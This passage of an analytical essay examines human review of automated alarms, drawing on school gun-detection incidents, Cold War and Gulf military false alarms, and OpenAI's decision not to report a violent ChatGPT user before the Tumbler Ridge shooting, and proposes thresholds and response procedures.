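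It should also publish the overturn rate, which is the share of live flags that reviewers cancel. By itself, this rate doesn't show whether reviewers who cancel 94% of flags are correcting a poor detector or dismissing real threats. The rate is much more informative when combined with test results.

Let H_r be the share of planted guns that reviewers confirm, F_r the share of planted lookalikes that they confirm, and C the share of live flags that they confirm, which is 1 minus the overturn rate. If reviewers treat live flags as they treat the tests, the share of live flags that are real is:

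(C − F_r) / (H_r − F_r)

Suppose reviewers confirm 95% of planted guns, 5% of planted lookalikes and 6% of live flags. Then about 1.1% of live flags show real guns, and the precision after review, the share of confirmed flags that show real guns, is about 18% (1.1% × 95% ÷ 6%). The company could estimate this without knowing the outcome of every alert, which would help in cases like the 771 unresolved alerts in New York.

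The estimate depends heavily on which lookalikes the tests use. If reviewers confirmed 6% of the harmless objects in live flags, instead of the 5% they confirmed in the tests, the same figures would imply that none of the live flags were real. An outside auditor could choose the test pictures from past flags that investigators had found to be harmless, and should include some that reviewers had wrongly confirmed, such as the clarinet.

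## Is there time for a person to decide?

A reviewer may have only seconds to look at a clarinet that they would recognise after a minute. Whether there is time for review depends on how long it takes, how much harm a real threat does meanwhile, and how much of that harm a faster response could prevent. An alert that goes out five seconds sooner may save nobody if the attack ends before help arrives.

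### Seventeen seconds at Antioch High School

ZeroEyes advertises that it can detect a gun, have a person verify it and send an alert in "as little as 3-5 seconds". That figure is a best case, and it doesn't include the time people need to act on the alert.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to the Metropolitan Nashville Police Department's *Antioch High School Shooting Case Investigative Update*. He killed a 16-year-old student and then himself. If he fired at an even rate, he fired two or three shots in the time ZeroEyes' fastest review takes. A 20-second review would have ended after the last shot. Even an instant alert could not have brought police from outside the school in time, though it might have warned people in other rooms.

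However, Omnilert's software never flagged the gun at Antioch, so slow review was not the problem there. *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, from WPLN News, reports a statement from Omnilert that the school or its district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras. Only one of these was in the cafeteria, and it pointed at a different part of the room. As far as the company knew, the attacker had kept the gun hidden until then. The software later flagged police officers' drawn guns on the same camera, which Omnilert offered as proof that it worked.

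The school district gave a slightly different explanation, that the attacker was too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Neither the district nor Omnilert is neutral. A student who survived the shooting is suing Omnilert, whose account shifts responsibility to whoever chose the cameras. But in both accounts the software had no usable view of the gun, so faster reviewers would have made no difference.

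Omnilert told Undark that it now recommends running gun detection on all eligible cameras where feasible. The district has added the software to more cameras and installed Evolv scanners in its middle and high schools. A scanner that found a hidden gun at the entrance could give staff minutes of warning, far more than they could gain by speeding up a five-second review.

### Petrov and the Soviet missile warning of 1983

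Missile warning and air defence provide the longest record of people judging alarms under pressure. The systems in the following cases predate today's AI, but their crews faced the same choice between trusting an alarm and waiting for more evidence.

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. Podvig (2025) points out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that there are almost no documents about such incidents, so the history depends largely on memoirs and interviews.

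Petrov decided that the alarm was false less than five minutes after it began, according to a press account repeated in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). He had learned to expect a massive attack, but his monitors showed only five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Ground radar showed no attack either, but it would not have detected real missiles until minutes later, so its readings were weak evidence if Petrov did decide within five minutes.

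Podvig writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation of the launch and then reported a false alarm to the higher command centre. Chatham House, a British research institute, also says that he passed the warning on as false. An account in the National Security Archive says instead that he decided not to notify his superiors at all, and that he could not relax until about 23 minutes later, when the missiles would have landed. According to Russia Matters, the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from cloud tops for missile launches.

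Petrov made the right judgement, but under the Soviet procedure a wrong one was unlikely to start a war by itself. As Podvig describes it, the General Staff would have validated the alarm and set up a call between the country's political and military leaders. If they agreed, they would have issued a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself launch any missiles. They would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

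The Soviet Union could wait before deciding how to respond because it expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Russia's published doctrine now allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, which could leave much less time to decide. Podvig thinks this wording may be meant partly to keep attackers uncertain.

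### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the decision from the ship's data tapes and interviews with the crew.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft, but people had to work out what type they were. It detected Flight 655 just after take-off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Under regional orders, ships labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

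A crew member then checked the aircraft's transponder, a radio that answers an identification signal with a code. The airliner was sending a civilian code, but his equipment was still pointed at the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced that the approaching plane was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the ship's command centre disputed that it was an F-14.

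Another crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. In fact it was climbing steadily, as Aegis correctly showed. The officer advising the captain passed on the false reports without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the right altitude at once. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude.

The captain, Will Rogers, was also directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of his ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning violently to aim the other. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire, but Rogers knew of the possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds. His crew repeatedly radioed warnings, but the pilots probably weren't listening to the civilian emergency channel during their climb, and the warnings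 did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about ten miles away.

Medical experts whom the investigators consulted suggested that the reports had been distorted by "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information into a story they already believe. Unlike automation bias, it led the crew away from what the machine showed. The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's data.

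The crew's knowledge of recent events made the mistake more convincing. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. These facts were relevant but didn't identify this aircraft.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. The head of US Central Command, which was responsible for the region, thought the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that correct information would have settled the question in the time left. The US military was investigating itself, without the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage, and it cleared its personnel of negligence.

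### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. One was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled it without warning in the cockpit. The battery did not have the codes loaded for another identification signal that all the coalition's aircraft used.

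The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft because of its flight path. But the crew had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and taught little about recognising false alarms.

The crew could not easily have consulted the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

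Less is publicly known about the other shooting. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that one of the two aircraft was classified as a ballistic missile. The shootings killed three people, two of them in the Tornado. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names Lieutenant Nathan White, an American, among the dead.

Both shootings illustrate the base-rate problem. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot batteries wrongly engaged two of its aircraft, or about one flight in 20,000. The batteries also engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If there were no other engagements, two out of 11, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. Most alarm systems have a far higher share of false alarms, but a US Army Research Laboratory review called the 18% rate unacceptable because each of these errors could kill a crew.

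The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that a July 2003 Army briefing had already advised running the batteries manually. The briefing also warned against "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries cut off from their headquarters, like the one that shot down the Tornado.

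Slower procedures would also have put the defence against real missiles at risk. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. A psychologist who worked on Patriot explains in a 2017 article for CNAS, a US think tank, that the system has both a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, so an organisation can vary the amount of human control with the threat.

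### Time and context in the military cases

Petrov relied partly on a guess about how the United States would attack. The Vincennes crew misread the aircraft's altitude, but they were also misled by recent Iranian activity that they had understood correctly. The Patriot crew checked the one transponder signal they could query and had little access to anything else. The difference between the cases is therefore not simply that Petrov used context, the Vincennes crew misread it and the Patriot crew ignored it.

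The cases also differ in how extra time would have helped. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado even if the Patriot crew had learned nothing new, because the software would have received more data. On the Vincennes, someone could have checked the altitude within seconds, so closer attention and a better display would have helped the crew more than another minute. In the Soviet case, the wider procedure allowed many minutes to pass before anyone did something irreversible.

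These cases are famous because of how they ended, so they cannot show how often people judge urgent alarms correctly. They do show that the number of seconds available is, by itself, a poor measure of whether a person has time to decide. A reviewer with the right records may do better in ten seconds than one working from the wrong records does in 60.

### Letting software take the reversible steps

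The Soviet preliminary command prepared for a response without committing the country to one. Alarm systems can use a similar compromise, in which software immediately takes steps that are easy to undo and a person decides on the rest.

A loudspeaker warning is a good candidate for automation because a mistaken one may only embarrass an employee working late. According to a press release for Argustron published by ITWeb, its software can speak directly to an intruder when it verifies a threat, and can also phone a response team. A mistaken phone call is harder to undo because the team may set off before anyone cancels it.

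A warning can also give the reviewer new information, since a delivery driver may answer and a burglar may run. But silence proves little, because the visitor may be deaf or may not understand the language. Similarly, the airliner's pilots probably never heard the warnings from the Vincennes.

In computer security, software can cut a computer's connection to the network, which is called containment. An intruder can then no longer use the computer to reach other machines, and an analyst can investigate before deciding whether to erase it. If the alarm was false, the analyst reconnects it. Disconnecting an office laptop for ten minutes does little harm, but disconnecting a computer that processes a shop's payments could stop sales, and disconnecting one that runs hospital equipment could endanger patients.

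How often automatic isolation would cut off harmless machines depends heavily on the detector's precision. If Microsoft's detector, which has a reported precision of 80.1%, isolated a computer after every alert, it would wrongly isolate about one machine for every four it isolated correctly. AIDA, the software that Tsegai and colleagues built, would cut off about 12 harmless machines for every compromised one if it isolated a computer after each escalation and only one alert in 1,000 were real. These ratios are calculated from detection tests rather than records of actual shutdowns.

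The harm from a wrongful isolation also grows until somebody reverses it. If analysts take six hours to reach the alert, the computer is unavailable for that long. An attacker might trigger false alarms to shut down important machines. An organisation could therefore let software isolate ordinary laptops but require an analyst's approval for critical servers. It could also set a time limit after which a senior analyst must review any isolation still in force.

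### Is a school lockdown reversible?

Staff can lift a lockdown in minutes, but they cannot undo all its effects. During the clarinet alert in Florida, students hid in the band room while an armed officer searched the school. A lockdown can also frighten students who don't learn that the alarm was false until it ends, and send parents hurrying to the school. If a school has several false lockdowns, students and staff may take the next one less seriously.

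Lockdowns would be frequent if software triggered them without human review. At the rough upper estimate of 14 flags a day, Baltimore County's schools could have 14 lockdowns a day in total, though very few of the flags would require the police. Skipping review would save a few seconds if reviewers worked at ZeroEyes' best advertised speed, or about two minutes if they took as long as the county's reviewers did to cancel the flag from Kenwood High School.

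A school could divide the lockdown into steps. Software might silently lock the outside doors while a reviewer checked the image, provided that people could still leave. Sirens, mass messages and a call to the police would wait for confirmation. Locked doors would slow an attacker who was still outside and give the reviewer more time, but they would do little against one already in the cafeteria.

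### How long a review can take

The earlier rule for acting on a flag can include the harm from delay. Let h be the harm that each second of delay adds when the threat is real, counting only harm that a faster response would prevent. As before, P is the probability that the threat is real, H_r and F_r are the shares of real threats and false flags that the reviewer confirms, and c is the cost of one review. Review is better than an immediate response if it takes less than:

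t = [(1 − P) × (1 − F_r) × C_false − P × (1 − H_r) × C_miss − c] / (P × H_r × h)

The top line is the harm that review prevents by cancelling false alarms, minus both the harm from wrongly cancelling real alarms and the cost of the review. The bottom line is the average harm per second of waiting.

Suppose a flag has a 50% chance of being real, a false response does 10 units of harm, a miss does 99, and each second of delay adds one unit. The reviewer confirms 95% of real threats and 1% of false flags, and each review adds 0.02 units. Each other row in the table changes one of these assumptions.

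| Assumption | Longest worthwhile review |
|---|---|
| Original numbers | about 5 seconds |
| A false response does 50 units of harm | about 47 seconds |
| Each second of delay does 0.1 units of harm | about 52 seconds |
| The flag has a 10% chance of being real | about 88 seconds |
| The reviewer confirms only 90% of real threats | none, however quick |

A reversible first step allows a longer review because it lowers h, the harm from each second of delay. If locking the outside doors cut h by 90%, the reviewer in the first row would have about 52 seconds instead of five. A reviewer who rushes may confirm fewer real threats, so a monitoring centre would have to measure accuracy and speed together.

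To apply the rule, the centre should time every review from the moment of the flag and use planted test images to measure how accuracy changes with time. Estimating h is harder. Investigators could reconstruct past attacks second by second, noting when a camera first had a clear view of the weapon, when each injury occurred, and when doors closed or help arrived. They could then estimate which injuries an earlier response would have prevented.

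The result would vary between attacks and over the course of a single attack. The attacker at Antioch did enormous harm in each of the 17 seconds, but reviewing the camera alerts faster would have prevented none of it.

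## Does human review lead to the right response?

A correct review prevents harm only if the people who respond act on it. In two recent cases, people reviewed a flag and harm still followed. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, reviewers cancelled a false alarm, but police still confronted a student at gunpoint. In June 2025, staff at OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, reviewed a user's conversations about violence, and the company decided not to tell the police. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

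### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools gave this timeline for the evening of 20 October 2025:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two senior school safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because school hours are over |
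| 7:23 p.m. | The first patrol officer arrives |

A member of the police department had therefore helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it to another officer. The principal's report was a second opinion on an image the reviewers had already rejected. It added no new evidence of a gun, but the precinct may have taken it as a new warning.

The message had also become more certain by the time it reached the patrol officers. Omnilert had flagged an object that might be a firearm, but the officers responded to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

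In WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Taki Allen, the 16-year-old student in the image, said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* reports that officers detained all four teenagers in the group and searched one of them. It places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the school district's timeline.

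### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints about the system. The Banner reported the office's findings in November 2025.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed the cancellation only after she had tried to contact safety staff and the police had told her the school grounds were clear.

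Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The inspector general recommended that the district's safety office review how many people receive alerts. The investigators also wanted staff to use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone would see an alert in the same format.

School officials told the investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The district had no attendance records, so the investigators could not confirm this. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given nobody individual training. They recommended training twice a year for the district's executives and the county police.

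Fewer than 1% of the system's alerts had required the police. A recipient who knew only this statistic should have expected any given alert to be a false alarm, but if nobody has explained the statistic to the recipient, a close-up of a supposed gun can easily outweigh it.

The inspector general also found no racial bias in the software, because it analyzes the object and its movement, not the person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that bias played a part, and he asked whether the principal would have reported a group of white students. His question is about people's decisions, which the finding doesn't cover. The finding is also incomplete for the software itself, because a detector that doesn't use race could still make more errors with, for example, dark hands in poor light. Investigators would have to compare its error rates for different students to find out.

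The district accepted the recommendations. It said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners that November, and it told administrators to take any concerns directly to the head of school safety or the head of schools. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, had told The Banner that very bad events have "multiple failure points". That fits Kenwood, where a clearer cancellation, a better-trained principal or a question from the precinct might each have prevented the stop.

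### The students' lawsuit and Omnilert's reply

In November 2026, current and former students sued the school district, the county police and Omnilert. Their claims include unreasonable search, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order barring the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures.

According to WMAR-2 News, the students allege that the principal "overrode" the cancellation. Their account conflicts with what she told the inspector general. If she knew that the safety office had cancelled the alert and called anyway, the district needs a firmer rule about who may call the police. If she missed the message, a clearer display might have been enough.

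The students also allege that the responding officers had the picture from the alert but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If this is true, the officers missed a chance to question the report, although they might have misread the picture, as Omnilert's own reviewer had. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, asked why the ten police recipients of the alert had not warned the officers on their way to the school. Some of the ten may not have studied the alert, or even opened it.

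The school district and the police declined to comment. Omnilert apologised for the students' fear, said that their experience "should not have happened" and wrote that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that everyone who received the alert had received the cancellation. The inspector general's account is compatible with that claim, since people can receive a message without reading it.

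### How many people can restart an alarm

Engel claims that the county has 12 false alarms a day, close to the earlier estimate of 14 alerts a day. Suppose that each alert goes to 15 people, and that each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly calling the police about it. Over a year, 12 alerts a day create about 65,700 opportunities for that mistake, and the chance of at least one needless call is about 48%. If only three people received each alert, it would be about 12%.

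All the numbers except Engel's are invented, but they show why the inspector general's recommendation to review the list of recipients may matter as much as the recommendation on training. Training has to work on every recipient every time, so having fewer recipients leaves fewer chances for someone to misread an alert.

A shorter list of alert recipients may leave out the principal, who could move students away from a real gun if told at once, or might know that the drama club is rehearsing with a toy pistol. A district could keep both advantages by alerting the principal only after the safety office has confirmed the threat or when the office has a question. In this case the office needed no more than two minutes to review the alert.

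### OpenAI's decision in June 2025

OpenAI described its review process in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, after the shooting. Software flags conversations that may involve violence or other forbidden uses. Trained staff then review the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software may miss intent or nuance. They can dismiss the flag or escalate it, and the company can ban the user.

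Staff investigate a small number of serious cases more deeply, using structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI tells the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Under the process in use a year earlier, OpenAI identified Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and closed it for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities". The company did not contact the police because it judged that the activity did not meet its threshold of an imminent threat, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and wounded 25 others before killing herself.

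Unnamed people gave The Wall Street Journal more detail about the decision. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises the newspaper's account, the user had described gun violence over several days. Some employees saw the descriptions as a sign of possible real-world violence and wanted to alert the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

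The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT, because she had a second account. A ban also does nothing about a danger outside the chatbot. When reviewers at Baltimore County's schools cancel a flag, it means they found no threat. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, had found something serious enough to close an account, but for about eight months the company treated the case as not serious enough to report.

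The requirement that a threat be imminent helps to explain this. It suits a call that sends officers to someone's door within the hour, but it works poorly for early warnings because a person may talk about violence long before choosing a day. Investigators trained in the Secret Service's method would instead have asked whether the user was moving towards an attack and interviewed people who knew her, whereas OpenAI's staff had only her conversations. The staff may have applied their threshold correctly and still reached the wrong result, because it could exclude an attack that was months away.

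### Who made the decision

Canadian ministers initially attributed the failure to human review. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said the technology had flagged the case and human assessors had chosen not to escalate it to the police. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* quotes Marc Miller, the culture minister, as calling the failure "fundamentally a human error".

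British Columbia's government, however, alleges in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026 that the review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national police force, and that company leaders refused. If that is right, calling the failure "human error" is accurate but misleading, because the reviewers closest to the evidence had reached the conclusion that the critics wanted. Blaming them would repeat the pattern Elish described, in which the nearest operator takes the blame for other people's choices.

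In its filing, the province also alleges that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Victims' families had already sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and aiding the shooting.

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims. It argues that they belong in British Columbia because many of the witnesses and records are there and the shooting raises questions about the province's own police, schools, mental health care and gun laws. In its short reply to the province's suit, the company expressed sympathy and promised to work with governments and police, but did not address the alleged recommendation.

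It has defended the decision itself by saying that the threshold was not met. Brian Fishman, who leads its policy on strategic risks, repeated this at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the murder of three girls in 2024. According to HeadTopics' summary, *Southport Inquiry*, he said that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls. The summary gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so it is weak evidence for the details of his testimony.

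It is hard to judge whether a call would have prevented the attack. Western Standard's *BC NDP government retains counsel to pursue legal action against OpenAI* reports that questions about officers' earlier dealings with the attacker's family over mental health and firearms remained unanswered in July 2026. The company knew about the conversations, and the police may have known about the guns. Someone who knew both facts could have reached a different conclusion from someone who knew only one. But officers who received the report might have found no legal ground to act.

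The RCMP's investigation was still open at that time, and a coroner's inquest was due to follow. The province said OpenAI had refused to give it the conversations. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reported that the company has since lost a legal attempt to keep them secret. The conversations should make it easier to judge how clear the warning was, although it will seem clearer to readers who know what happened next than it could have in June 2025.

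### Similar conversations with different outcomes

Mint reports that OpenAI staff from several departments discussed about ten difficult cases at a meeting in the summer of 2025. In one case, the company had told the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting.

Another concerned a teenager in Texas, who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school with ChatGPT. He uploaded pictures of himself with a gun, a map of the building and photographs of students he wanted to imagine killing. OpenAI did not report him, and the employees knew of no violence he had committed since.

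The decision in both the Texas and Tumbler Ridge cases was not to report, but only the Tumbler Ridge decision preceded a massacre. The outcome in Texas does not show that the decision there was right. The teenager had a gun, a map and chosen victims, which is much of what a threat investigator looks for, and reporting him could have been justified even if he would never have hurt anyone.

OpenAI has also reported users whose conversations were more explicit. A 25-year-old man told ChatGPT in detail how he intended to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. The software flagged the messages, an employee reviewed them, and the company informed the FBI, which passed the case to investigators in Florida. A court gave him eight years' probation and barred him from owning guns, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, which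 cites the German newspaper Bild.

In this case, every step worked, from the software's flag to the court. The decision also appears to have been easier than the one in Tumbler Ridge, because the user had named a victim and a method. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the threat.

### More than 200 referrals in a quarter

OpenAI's rules and practice have changed since the shooting. In its April post, it said its criteria are flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning the target, means and timing of planned violence. The company also said it would report the Tumbler Ridge account if it appeared today. Maggie Harrison Dupré was unimpressed by the post and called its commitments "unobjectionable" in *Too Little, Too Late*.

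In a post on 30 October 2026, *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account.

According to Mint, the company used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year. The new rate of 200 a quarter is 27 to 53 times as high. Some of the increase probably comes from a lower threshold, but more users, better detection or a broader definition of a referral would also raise the number. The sources also differ, since unnamed employees supplied the older figure and the company supplied the newer one.

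Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI also did not break the total down by country or outcome. The published total would be the same whether the referrals led to 150 arrests or to 150 needless visits.

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised to include relevant data and anonymised examples. The most useful data would be the number of accounts at each stage, from flag to referral, and what the police found when they followed up.

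### How many more innocent people a lower threshold reports

At the 2025 meeting, the investigations team wanted far more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company warned that reporting too many people could cause harm, particularly when police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. The police response at Kenwood caused serious harm. Allen went into therapy and avoids the benches where he was sitting when the police came, his grandfather told The Banner.

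With a lower threshold, staff will report more innocent people, and that number can rise much faster than the number of attackers they catch. Suppose staff review 10,000 worrying accounts in a year and ten of the users will attack someone. The staff rank the accounts by how dangerous they seem and refer the top ones. The figures in the table are invented but follow the usual pattern, in which the clearest cases come first.

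| Accounts referred | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Others reported for each additional attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| 200 | 6 | 194 | about 56 |
| 800 | 8 | 792 | 299 |

With 800 referrals, the company reports an average of 99 other people for every attacker, but the ratio is worse for the referrals added last. Going from 200 referrals to 800 catches two more attackers and reports 598 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 299 for each additional attacker.

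Under the threshold rule for acting on a flag, the last step is worthwhile only if failing to report a future attacker is at least 299 times as harmful as reporting somebody else. Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting, but it applies only if a report always prevents the attack. If the police could stop only one in five of the attackers reported to them, the ratio would have to be about 1,500.

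The harm of a needless referral depends on how the police respond. They might quietly check whether the person owns a gun or has appeared in earlier reports, or they might send officers with guns drawn. OpenAI sets the threshold for referral but does not control the response, though it can influence it by telling the police what the user wrote, how confident the reviewers are and whether anything suggests a date. Burglar-alarm centres already give the police an alarm level for this reason. A similar scale for conversations could separate emergencies from cases that deserve a few days of inquiry. Whether a threat is "imminent" would then determine how quickly the police respond, not whether they hear about the user.

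### Who should set the threshold

Canadian privacy law lets a company give personal information to the authorities if it believes there is a risk of significant harm, but does not require it to, leaving the decision to the company. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, told Global News that it is risky to let AI developers decide for themselves what counts as an appropriate safety framework.

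The company's interests also differ from the public's. Users who fear being reported may leave, while the injuries from an attack fall on other people, so the company has a reason to report too little. Lawsuits and bad publicity can push it to report almost everyone instead, which would protect it from blame but give the police hundreds of weak cases.

Governments could set the threshold by law, but they would need to know how the current one works. Solomon said in April 2026 that ministers did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold", and he warned against regulating too quickly because of one hard case. A law could at least require companies to publish their criteria and results, whatever threshold it set.

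OpenAI has published a clearer standard for government requests. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data if it receives valid legal process or believes in good faith that an emergency poses a danger of death or serious injury. The policy applies only when an official asks, and in June 2025 the police could not have asked about a user they had no reason to suspect.

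### Too many people who could act, and too few

At Kenwood, the safety staff had the authority to decide whether the threat was real and decided correctly, but the hand-off failed. More than a dozen people had the same image, and any of them could call the police.

The dispute at OpenAI is over the threshold and who set it. If British Columbia's account is correct, the people who had read the conversations wanted to act but lacked the authority. Requiring several people to agree also misses some real threats, as with two rounds of gun review. If reviewers, investigators and executives each approved 80% of the cases that deserve a referral, and their errors were unrelated, only about half of those cases would reach the police.

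Another reviewer would therefore not help in either case. Kenwood's safety staff had already correctly cancelled the alert, and a second cancellation could also have gone unread. Another reviewer at OpenAI might only have sided with the employees who, according to The Wall Street Journal, lost the argument.

### What a response procedure needs

One person has to be responsible for deciding how to respond to an alert. In Baltimore County, that should be whoever is on duty in the safety office, with a named deputy for evenings and weekends. Everyone else who receives an alert would contact that person instead of the police. The one exception is that a principal who sees a gun directly, not just in Omnilert's image, should call 911 at once.

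At a chatbot company, the owner should have read the conversation or the reviewers' full account of it. If an executive can overrule that person, the executive becomes the owner and should have to record the reasons. Investigators could then find out who decided without relying on leaks and lawsuits.

A cancellation must reach everyone who learned of the alert, including people who heard about it second-hand. Omnilert could send a cancellation to the 15 original recipients, but it had no automatic way to reach a precinct that learned of the alert by phone. Whoever passes on an alert should therefore be responsible for passing on its cancellation. The precinct can help by asking any caller whether the report comes from Omnilert and then checking its status with the safety office. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, three times as long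 as the review had taken.

Someone looking at the image may miss a cancellation sent as a separate text message. If the page showing the image changed to "cancelled" in large letters, the person zooming in on the hand would see it. The software could also ask each recipient to acknowledge the cancellation and give the safety office a list of those who had not.

The threshold for reporting an account should be written down, with examples. OpenAI's published wording still requires an imminent and credible risk, but the company says it would now report an account that it judged in 2025 to fall short of an imminent threat. It has therefore reached opposite decisions about the same conversations under similar wording. A page of anonymised cases, each with the decision and the reasons, would guide reviewers better than the phrase alone. The company could then give the same cases to reviewers who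 had not seen the answers and measure how often they agreed.

Publishing every detail would help people avoid detection, so a company might show the full examples only to regulators and auditors. It could still publish the general rule and the results.

Companies also need police contacts in place before an emergency. According to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026), British Columbia's government said that OpenAI asked it for contact details for the RCMP two days after the shooting. Company representatives had met a provincial official the day before that request, at a meeting arranged weeks earlier, but did not mention the account. OpenAI later promised to establish a direct contact with the force. A company with users around the world needs a list of such contacts in its procedure as well as a threshold.

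Finally, there has to be a way to reopen a closed case. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but its April post describes no equivalent for an employee who thinks the company should have called the police. That employee could ask someone outside the original group for a second decision. New evidence should also reopen a case automatically. For instance, if a banned user returns under another account, the reviewers should read the old and new conversations together. They could also re-examine cases that narrowly missed the threshold after a month.

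Reopening a case requires keeping records about people who may have done nothing wrong, some of them teenagers. A company should therefore keep these records only for near misses, restrict who can read them, and delete them after a fixed period if nothing new appears.

In Baltimore County, a principal who doubts a cancellation needs someone who will answer the phone at seven in the evening. The district could cheaply measure how long every recipient takes to learn of a cancellation by sending a practice alert at an unannounced time and then cancelling it. It would have to warn police dispatchers beforehand in case someone called them.
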